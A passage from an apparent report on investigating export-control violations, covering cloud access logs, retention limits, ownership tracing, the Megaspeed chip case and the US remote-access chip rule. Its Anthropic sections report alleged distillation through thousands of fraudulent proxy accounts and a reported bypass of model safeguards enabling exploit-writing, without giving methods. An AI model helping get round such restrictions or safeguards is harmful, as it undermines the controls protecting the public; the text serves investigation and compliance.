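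Rented machines can also hide where a downloader is. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, a request from a rented virtual machine with a public address appears under the machine's address, not that of the person controlling it. If the machine has no public address and belongs to a different organisation from the file, the log replaces the address with a general label. Somebody in Beijing who signs in to a machine in Virginia and downloads a file to it may therefore leave no foreign address in the file owner's log. The investigator would have to look for a later transfer out of the rented machine.

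The delivery log gives the file's identifier and size. If the program is 400 megabytes and the server sent 400 megabytes without an error, the download was almost certainly complete. If it sent 3 megabytes, the user may have received nothing usable. A log can also overstate the number of downloads, because some download programs fetch a large file in pieces and the log may record 20 pieces as 20 downloads. File names are weak identifiers because companies reuse them for new versions. A hash is a better identifier. It is a short value that a standard formula calculates from the contents of a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If a copy on a suspect's laptop has the same hash as the file on the server, the two are identical for all practical purposes.

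The last step is to find the file's export classification, and companies often get it wrong. JD Supra reports that most of the violations in the RTX case came from mistakes about which rules covered the data. Boeing sent data about the new Air Force One to five employees in India as part of a larger delivery of less strictly controlled technology. A label in the company's database therefore proves only how the company classified a file, and an engineer may have to read the contents and classify them again under the rules in force at the time. Some cases need less of this work. For example, the embargo on Iran covered both SAP's encryption software and its ordinary business software.

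Even the licence record can be false. A compliance specialist at a Boeing subsidiary fabricated five export licences, which the company then used for seven shipments to Portugal and Turkey. The investigator should look for the licence in the government's database.

With all these records, the investigator can show that a particular account received a particular controlled file at an address in Iran, not just that it could have. The investigator still cannot tell from them who was using the account or whether anyone read the file.

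When someone sends a file by e-mail, the sender's mail server records the recipient, the time, the size of the message and whether the other server accepted it. The sent folder often keeps the attachment. In the Boeing case, an employee forwarded an e-mail with controlled Air Force One documents to two colleagues in India, and staff at a subsidiary sent a possible supplier in Canada nine drawings related to torpedo decoys. After reading the drawings, officials decided they would have refused a licence. E-mail is often easier to prove than a download because the message identifies both parties and contains the file, but an address at a foreign company does not prove where the recipient was when the message arrived.

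### Why most location alerts are false

A company with millions of downloads cannot rebuild each one, so it screens them by location and examines the alerts. Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms if prohibited downloads are rare. Take an invented company with one million downloads, of which 1,000 are prohibited. Its check catches 99 per cent of the prohibited downloads and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

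| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lawful | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts, about 9 per cent, are real. An alert by itself therefore falls far short of even the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Reviewing each alert for ten minutes would take 1,830 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

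The check performs worse when people hide their location. If half of the prohibited users disguise theirs completely, it catches 495 prohibited downloads and misses 505, and fewer than 5 per cent of its alerts are correct. The downloads it misses will also tend to be deliberate violations.

A second check of a different kind helps a great deal. Suppose the company searches its contract files for signs that each flagged account is linked to Iran, and this check keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 1,390 alerts remain, of which 64 per cent are real, but 99 real ones have been dropped. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. Running a second location database over the same addresses would add little, because a VPN would hide the user's location from both.

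Repeated alerts on one account need the same caution. If the geolocation database places a customer's office in the wrong country, that one error can produce 50 alerts. The investigator should check whether the alerts come from different IP addresses and whether any evidence other than location supports them.

### How long the logs last

The EAR's five-year recordkeeping rule applies to the exporter, which is usually the cloud provider's customer and not the provider. The rule covers records of export transactions in general terms and does not mention access logs, so a company has some room to argue that it did not have to keep them. The five years start from the export, or from a later reexport or the end of the transaction. For sanctions cases like SAP's, the Treasury extended its recordkeeping requirement from five years to ten in March 2025.

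By default, the main cloud services keep records for far less time than either period, and many do not record downloads at all. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps a free record of the past 90 days of "management events", such as creating or deleting a machine, according to its *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Reading a file is a "data event", which customers have to switch on and pay to record, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Even then, data events do not appear in the standard event history, so an investigator who searches only there could wrongly conclude that nobody had downloaded anything.

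Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has similar defaults. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* explains that Azure deletes the activity log after 90 days and that the log does not usually include read operations. Microsoft keeps sign-in records for seven days on its free plan and 30 days on its paid ones. Google Cloud turns off logs of access to data by default for nearly all services, and keeps them for 30 days once a customer turns them on. It writes no audit log of who downloads a file that the owner has made public. Its longest default retention period is 400 days, for administrative and login records, according to the security company Cado Security. Google generally keeps log data for its office software, Workspace, for six months.

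The table below applies these defaults to a hypothetical case in which someone downloads a controlled file on 1 January 2025 and a whistleblower reports it 14 months later, on 1 March 2026.

| Log | Default period | Does it record file downloads? | Gone by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft sign-in log | 7 or 30 days | No, only sign-ins | 8 or 31 January 2025 |
| Google Cloud data access log | 30 days, if switched on | Yes | 31 January 2025 |
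| Amazon event history | 90 days | No | 1 April 2025 |
| Azure activity log | 90 days | Usually not | 1 April 2025 |
| Google Workspace logs | Generally 6 months | For stored documents, on some plans | About 1 July 2025 |
| Google Cloud administrative log | 400 days | No | 5 February 2026 |

None of these logs survives, and the last disappeared 24 days before the report. The exporter would have had to keep records of the transaction until 2030.

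A careful company can keep its logs for years. Google Cloud lets customers retain audit logs for up to 3,650 days, according to *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*, and Azure customers can keep activity records for up to 12 years. SAP and Boeing evidently had some kind of long-lived records. SAP began to investigate in 2017 and could still count downloads from 2010, and in or after December 2017 Boeing could report on downloads from 2013.

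If the logs are gone, the content delivery company may have kept its own for longer. The investigator may also still have the contract, invoices, e-mails, support requests, backups and any copy of the file on the recipient's computer. These records can show that the customer had the right to download a program and probably used it, but the exact date and address of the download often can't be recovered. A provider's monthly bill may show that an unusual amount of data left the account, but not which file it was. A copy on the recipient's computer is the best substitute for the logs, because the computer usually records when the file arrived.

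### Preserving the logs and using them in court

An investigator's first task after receiving a lead is to stop automatic deletion. US law lets the government require a provider of communications or remote computing services to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while investigators seek a court order or other legal authority to obtain them. The request cannot recover deleted logs or oblige the provider to start collecting new ones. Under the EAR, once BIS or another agency has asked a company for a record, the company may not destroy it without written permission, even after the five-year retention period ends. Different procedures apply to logs held abroad.

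The investigator next copies the logs without changing them. A good collection includes the original files, not just screenshots or a spreadsheet, and records the search that produced them, the time zone and the name of everyone who handled the copy. The investigator calculates a hash of each file at once, and anyone can repeat the calculation before trial to check that the copy is unchanged. AWS offers a similar check for saved results of log searches, which shows whether anybody altered or deleted them after delivery. A hash can reveal only changes made after it was calculated, so it would not show that an administrator had falsified a log earlier.

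Some default logs are partly protected from tampering before that point. Amazon describes its event history as immutable, and Azure's customers cannot change or delete entries in the activity log. A suspect who controls the account therefore can't edit these records, but can wait for them to expire after 90 days.

In an American criminal trial, the prosecution has to show that a log is authentic, meaning it is what the prosecution claims, and that the rule against hearsay does not exclude it. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside court, offered as proof that it is true. The main exception for company records covers those that an organisation makes routinely in the course of its business, at or near the time of the event recorded. Download logs normally qualify, but the judge can still exclude them if the defence shows that the source or the method of preparation was untrustworthy.

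Several appeals courts have held that the hearsay rule does not apply to records that a machine produces without human input, because no person made a statement. The parties then argue over whether the system was working properly. Britain's Post Office scandal shows why that matters. English courts long presumed that computers worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and more than 900 people who ran post offices were convicted in cases that relied on faulty accounting software.

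Since December 2017 the federal rules of evidence have let a qualified person authenticate electronic records by certifying in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy matches the original, which is usually checked by comparing hashes. The prosecution must give the defence notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate, but it no longer has to call an engineer to testify just to introduce a log that nobody disputes.

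A certificate does not cover the interpretation of the log. If an analyst has turned 25,000 IP addresses into a table of countries for the trial, the table is the analyst's work, not an ordinary business record. The prosecution can use it as a summary if the defence can inspect the underlying logs. The analyst should expect questions about VPNs, the age of the location database and the number of false alarms. Tables from a company's internal investigation raise the same issue, because the company prepares them for lawyers and regulators rather than in the normal course of business. The raw logs are therefore worth keeping even when the company has admitted everything.

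These rules matter less in a civil case before BIS, where the administrative law judge does not have to follow the courts' rules of evidence. The judge can accept any relevant material and give it the weight it deserves. A log with an incomplete history may therefore be usable against a company in a civil case even if a criminal court would exclude it.

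## Finding out who is behind a cloud account

A complete and authentic log shows what an account did. But for advanced chips, whether the supplier needed a licence often depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The name and payment card on the account do not prove where that is.

A payment card shows only that a bank issued it to somebody and that the charge went through. If a Singapore bank issued the card to a Singapore company with two local directors, every detail on the account may be true, and the company may still be wholly owned by a group in Shenzhen. Customers who rent thousands of chips usually sign a contract and pay by bank transfer instead. That leaves better records, but a transfer identifies the account that paid without showing who funded it.

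### An invented chain from Hangzhou to Johor

Northlake, an invented AI company, has its headquarters in Hangzhou. It owns a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which owns Tanglin Data in Singapore. Tanglin rents 1,000 chips from Meru Cloud, a Malaysian reseller that leases space and power from a data-centre operator in Johor. The operator knows Meru and Meru knows Tanglin, but perhaps nobody outside the group knows that Northlake owns Tanglin.

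| Link | Document that would expose it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Northlake owns the holding company | The holding company's register of shareholders; Northlake's group accounts | The holding company's agent in the islands; Northlake and its auditors |
| The holding company owns Tanglin | Tanglin's entry in the Singapore company register | Anyone who buys a copy |
| Tanglin rents from Meru | Service contract, invoices, bank transfers | Tanglin, Meru and their banks |
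| Meru leases from the operator | Lease, electricity bills, list of people allowed into the building | The operator and Meru |
| Northlake's engineers use the chips | Administrator accounts, sign-in records, support requests | Meru, or Tanglin if it manages its own users |

The link between Northlake and the holding company is probably the hardest to prove. The register of shareholders is not generally open to the public, so a foreign investigator would need help from the authorities in the islands. If Northlake sells shares on a stock exchange, its annual report may list the holding company, which would make that help unnecessary.

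An accurate register can also mislead if the registered owner is a nominee, someone who holds shares in their own name for another person under a private agreement. If Tanglin's registered owner is a nominee, an investigator who relies only on the Singapore register will identify the wrong parent. Better evidence would be the nominee agreement, the bank record of who paid for the shares, or e-mails in which somebody else tells the directors what to do.

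Northlake might also lend the money to Tanglin rather than own the company. Tanglin would then have no Chinese parent on paper or in fact, and a test based on headquarters might not cover it. But lenders like to register their claims on a borrower's assets, because an unregistered claim may be worth little if the borrower goes bankrupt. A search for registered pledges can therefore reveal a backer who is not listed as a shareholder.

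Some restrictions, such as the Entity List, depend on a company's name instead of its headquarters. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended that rule in November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, if a listed company forms a new subsidiary, the list's restrictions don't cover the subsidiary unless it is listed too. A chip supplier still has to find out where the subsidiary's ultimate parent is headquartered.

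### Know-your-customer checks and how they fail

Banks have run know-your-customer checks for decades, and cloud providers have borrowed much of the method. A thorough check covers the customer's identity, ownership, source of funds and intended use, and the provider keeps repeating it while the account is open.

To establish identity, the provider collects a certificate of incorporation, confirms with the register that the company exists and checks the passport of the person who signs. Forged papers can defeat these checks, but a well-funded buyer hardly needs them, because forming a genuine company in Singapore is cheap and quick. The identification may also be out of date within days if the customer lends or sells its login.

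The provider asks for a chart of the customer's direct and indirect owners and compares it with public registers. Where a register is closed, the provider can do little more than accept a signed declaration. Ownership thresholds can also leave out someone with substantial voting power. Suppose the provider asks only about people with a stake of 25 per cent or more, and a founder owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 40 per cent of the customer. Multiplying the two stakes gives 24 per cent, so the chart omits the founder, even though the founder controls the holding company and can vote its entire 40 per cent.

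A customer's finances often reveal more about who is behind an account than its ownership chart does. A company with $6 million in the bank that orders $500 million of computing power ought to explain how it will pay, and the provider can ask for audited accounts, loan agreements and proof that payments come from an account in the customer's own name. But if a hidden backer sends the money to the customer first, the payment will still come from the customer's account, and only the customer's bank can see the earlier transfer.

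Intended use is probably the weakest part of a customer check, because the customer reports it on a form. A company that plans to train a model for the Chinese military can write that the model will recommend videos. The provider usually cannot disprove this without looking at what runs on the machines, which its contract may forbid.

Continuing review means screening customers again when governments update their lists, asking about changes of ownership, and noticing when an account that always signed in from Singapore starts signing in from Hangzhou. It fails mostly because providers neglect it. A provider that reviews customers once a year can miss the sale of a customer's company for 11 months, and a provider that finds a problem has to give up revenue. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS suggested checking whether a buyer of advanced chips was founded after the controls of October 2022.

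Resellers weaken all of these checks. In the invented chain, the operator in Johor could check Meru perfectly and still learn nothing about Tanglin, unless the lease gave it the right to ask about Meru's customers.

### The 2024 proposal and the H200 conditions

The United States came close to making such checks a general legal duty for cloud providers. A January 2021 executive order directed the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers. An October 2023 order directed it to also require reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule covering both and took comments until the end of April.

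Under the proposal, American providers of infrastructure as a service would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, which in practice means asking all customers whether they are foreign. Providers would have collected names, addresses, means of payment, e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and the network addresses customers signed in from. They would also have had to identify a customer's beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25 per cent of it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed their own identification programmes. Providers would have kept the records for two years after an account closed, compared with five years under the EAR.

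These details would have helped an investigator a good deal, but they do not match the test for chips, which depends on where a company has its headquarters. A beneficial owner is a person, and a large listed group may have no individual shareholder with close to 25 per cent. The proposal also covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Singapore company that bought its own chips and rented them out would not have had to identify anyone.

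In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the basis for the AI reports, but left the 2021 order in place. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. American providers may run the same checks voluntarily or to avoid breaking other rules, but the proposal does not oblige them to.

The January 2026 rule on chips for China is narrower and has legal force. It lets BIS consider licence applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie, the exporter must vouch for the buyer's customer checks and certify that no prohibited military user or listed party will get the chips or use them remotely. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also confirm that nobody will pass model weights trained on them to a user not disclosed in the licence, unless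 BIS agrees.

The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent there. An investigator can compare this list with access logs and invoices. If a Chinese company appears in the logs but not on the list, either the list was wrong from the start or the buyer has since added a customer. The list doesn't have to include companies from anywhere else, even Myanmar, which is also in Country Group D:5.

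Most of the promises concern things the exporter cannot see. An American chip seller certifies what a Chinese data centre will find out about its customers, and the data centre has little reason to report a customer it wants to keep. BIS would still need evidence from inside China to punish a false certificate.

Under the rule, exports to a buyer in Shanghai can qualify for case-by-case review, but exports of the same chips to a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary still face a presumption of refusal. A Chinese group that wants chips in Singapore therefore has a strong reason to use a company that does not look like its subsidiary.

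### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It had imported about 136,000 of them, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, according to customs data that Bloomberg analysed. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, including the company's ownership history.

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company. In 2023, five months after the United States introduced its chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. That November she sold it to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. Any ownership chart from that week would have shown a Singaporean owner and no Chinese parent.

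The sale may not have changed who controlled Megaspeed. Megaspeed says that Huang left on 30 August 2025, nearly two years after the sale. Park (2026), relaying the Associated Press for the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that the Singapore authorities have investigated her as Megaspeed's chief executive, chair and main controlling shareholder. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, says only that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

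Megaspeed's financing is better documented. The company had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and later imported chips worth about 800 times that. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes corporate records of an agreement dated 18 June 2024. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The pledge was still active in November 2026, though Apex would not have appeared in a chart of Megaspeed's shareholders.

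Apex paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance on the same day, according to records found by Bloomberg and described in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed's chip imports began within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit for rented computing power. That is plausible, since new cloud companies often need a guaranteed customer before they can buy chips, but the payment would cover only about a tenth of the $4.6 billion. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have supplied billions, but the published records do not show this.

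The News International's *Megaspeed's $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026) reports that Reuters later obtained internal Megaspeed records of 110 contracts from 2024 and 2025. The contracts were worth $13.3 billion and had links to Alibaba and to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Their total value is nearly three times that of the known imports. The difference may be because some orders never arrived, some equipment appears in more than one contract, or some equipment went elsewhere.

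None of this proves an export violation, because renting chips outside China to a Chinese customer generally needed no licence before the remote access rule. Investigators needed to show that chips had physically gone to China or that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. Having a Chinese parent would be hard to establish even if a Chinese citizen secretly owned Megaspeed personally, because it would be unclear whether the company had an "ultimate parent" headquartered in China.

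The evidence about where the chips are conflicts. Nvidia said that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times, that every chip was there and that the company had no Chinese shareholders. But Nvidia was not a disinterested inspector, because Megaspeed was such a large customer. Bloomberg found no clear proof of smuggling but did find that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its data centres seemed able to hold. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the suggested gap in Malaysia at tens of thousands of chips.

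According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. If so, the case differs from the ten software and data cases described earlier, none of which is known to have begun that way. Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American and Singaporean officials also inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang that month, but the statement does not include their findings.

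A week earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). But the government says the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June inspection. Both accounts could be partly right, because civil investigators often step back when prosecutors take over. Since February 2025, Singapore has had its own inquiry into possible false declarations connected with server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

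On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put seven companies on the Entity List, including Apex, Speedmatrix, three Megaspeed companies and Swiftdata, Megaspeed's current owner. It cited a significant risk that they were diverting chips or might do so in future. BIS can list a company because of such a risk without proving a violation. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, has hired outside lawyers and has promised an internal investigation.

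On 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They accuse him of placing server orders through his own companies to hide that the real buyers were Megaspeed and customers in China, and of coordinating shipments to China. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation against Megaspeed so far.

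Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*. He and one of his two co-defendants are fugitives. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, the third defendant, Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and a broker charged earlier pleaded guilty in October. The indictment charges no companies. The $2.5 billion covers the whole alleged scheme, including other customers, so it does not measure what Megaspeed received.

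If the allegation is true, the server maker's compliance staff were checking the wrong companies. Shao's firms existed and could presumably have passed an identity check. A "no sell" list would not have stopped them either, because it works only against buyers who order in their own names.

The data-centre operators may have some of the best remaining evidence. One of them, Bridge Data Centres, has removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware. That protects Bridge, but an investigator would first want it to preserve the lease, entry records and electricity readings, which could show how many chips ever ran there.

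### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

A company that rents out thousands of chips can meet its customers, but AI companies also sell access to their models online, where a customer may need only an e-mail address, a phone number and a card. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one and does not require the stronger model's weights.

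*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have caught little. The pattern became visible only when Anthropic compared accounts.

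Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 its terms have also excluded companies in other countries that are more than half owned by companies based in China. The accused companies allegedly got around these restrictions through commercial proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, the service replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers. These services are in the same position as Meru in the invented chain, except that Anthropic had no contract with them that gave it a right to ask questions.

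Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It relied on network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used the request data to trace them to particular researchers. The request data for Moonshot matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

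The links to named employees are the strongest evidence here. Timing is much weaker, because any serious user may switch to a better model on the day it is released. Shared payment methods can show that a single organisation ran a group of accounts without identifying it, and that organisation could be a proxy service. Even a correct match to an employee does not prove that the employer ordered the work.

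Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders cannot check the matches because it has not published the underlying records. Its evidence was enough to close the accounts, which does not require proof to a court's standard. It might support a civil claim if the raw data is as strong as Anthropic describes. A criminal case would need more, such as internal company messages or training data that contains Claude's answers.

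None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic described the conduct as a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It did not call the conduct an export violation, which would have been hard to argue under BIS's long-standing view of cloud services.

### The June 2026 letter

Four months later, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a much harder identification problem. A letter of 12 June 2026, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that Commerce acted after an American company told officials that researchers had found a way past the models'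 safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Tracing ownership is little use for such a requirement, which depends on the status of each user. A Chicago law firm with an American owner and an American bank may still have a Canadian lawyer using its account. Network addresses don't help much either, because sorting users by location could misclassify both a German student in Boston and an American on holiday in Rome. To comply, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence for everyone who used the models, including people who shared a company account.

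Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. In a second letter on 26 June, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the requirement for Mythos 5. This made the problem manageable, because Anthropic could check a short list of organisations and leave each one to answer for its employees. Commerce did not exempt anyone for Fable 5 in that letter.

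As Mayer Brown explain, Commerce based the letter on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. It had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as a release, although BIS still had the three cloud opinions on its website that indicated otherwise. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and Commerce had never used it to require licences for every foreign person.

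Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, soon sued to cancel the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. The pending Remote Access Security Act gives that argument some support, since Congress would have little need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. The government could reply that the bill may only clarify a power BIS already has.

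The suit was still pending at the end of June. The shutdown did not last. Anthropic later made a successor to Fable 5 generally available but continued to restrict Mythos to approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). No court is known to have decided whether Commerce could treat online use of a model as an export, so the department could try the same approach with another company.

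## Measuring how much computing power was supplied and what it was used for

To prove a violation, an investigator who has traced a cloud customer to a parent company in China also needs evidence of how much computing power was supplied, and sometimes of what it was used for. Only above a certain amount of computing power does the remote access rule restrict supplying chips for such a customer to use, and it exempts one kind of work.

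### What the remote access rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if a party has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will give a D:5 company direct or indirect access to a "significant volume of computing power". The data centre can be in any foreign country, and BIS decides licence applications case by case.

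A volume is significant if its aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The aggregate is the sum of every chip's TPP, according to the copy of the EAR published by CustomsMobile. The rule covers the chips, servers that contain them and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory.

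If a manufacturer in Taiwan builds a covered American chip into a server, the chip still needs a licence once a party knows about the prohibited use, however small a share of the server's value it represents. The exemption that often places foreign products with little American content outside the EAR does not apply in this case.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Suppose a provider rents a D:5 company 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips in Johor and another 400 across the strait in Batam. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, and the two together about 12.7 million. To count the two sites together, BIS would need evidence that they are linked, such as a shared job scheduler, copies of the same data at both and heavy traffic between them. A customer could also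 split its use among unrelated providers, each of which would see only its own share.

It is less clear whether operators should count different customers' chips together. BIS's explanation refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building, no single customer comes near the threshold, but the building's total exceeds it. A cautious operator would use the total, and the industry can ask for clarification in public comments until 19 January 2027.

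The rule controls the supply of chips for a known use and does not declare remote access to be an export. It can also apply to chips that are already abroad, because the EAR's term "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. If an operator in Johor bought 2,000 chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a D:5 company, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if no server moves and the operator had no part in the original export.

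The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because delivering an American chip to an American data centre is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the rental itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to vet their customers and find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even through other companies. BIS's summary of the rule does not list the usage records that a data centre must keep. The EAR's general five-year record-keeping rule covers records of the export or transfer, but an operator could argue that it does not cover hourly measurements of what the chips were doing, as with download logs.

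A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan, a reporter at The Next Web. BIS should be able to use the licence applications and reports to count the chips reaching those countries without relying on the data centres' own records.

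The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not enforce all this with much enthusiasm. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, former State Department official Chris McGuire concluded that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". That is an outsider's inference, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also accused Commerce of obstructing action for months.

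### Services that began before the rule

A data centre that was already supplying more than the threshold to D:5 companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

BIS does not mention a fine there, possibly for a legal reason. If a data centre's chips arrived in 2025 and their use has not changed since, it is hard to identify an export, reexport or transfer after the rule began. BIS can still refuse the operator its next shipment, which could hurt a cloud company more than a fine, because its customers will soon want newer chips.

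The rule also makes claims about whether the earlier deployments were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". The operators' case rests on BIS's old cloud opinions. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from them that, before November, export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips could not be sent without a licence. An operator that followed published opinions for years can reasonably object if BIS now treats its business as a violation.

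The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the new control as "a logical extension" of older ones, chiefly the 2023 licence requirement that covers D:5 companies. BIS has made an important change in how it describes that older requirement. Its May *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) referred to exports "to" such companies, while the November rule refers to exports "for" them.

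A Malaysian company that buys 5,000 chips and rents them all to one Chinese group has not exported anything to that group. But BIS could argue that the company bought the chips for the group, especially if the group paid in advance and chose the hardware. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider with hundreds of customers. No court is known to have ruled on this argument.

The dispute makes it risky for operators to apply for a licence to continue an existing service. The application would presumably have to name the customer and state how much computing power it receives. If BIS later decided that the original supply of chips was illegal, the application would be some of the best evidence against the applicant.

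### How many chips reach the threshold

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. The TPP formula uses the speed without sparsity, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, so 758 chips exceed the threshold.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because its main improvement is in memory. AMD's competing MI325X comes in just under the limit of 21,000 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set in January for case-by-case review of exports to China. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers. The table uses the makers' published speeds, without sparsity:

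| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold | Their combined 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 575 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
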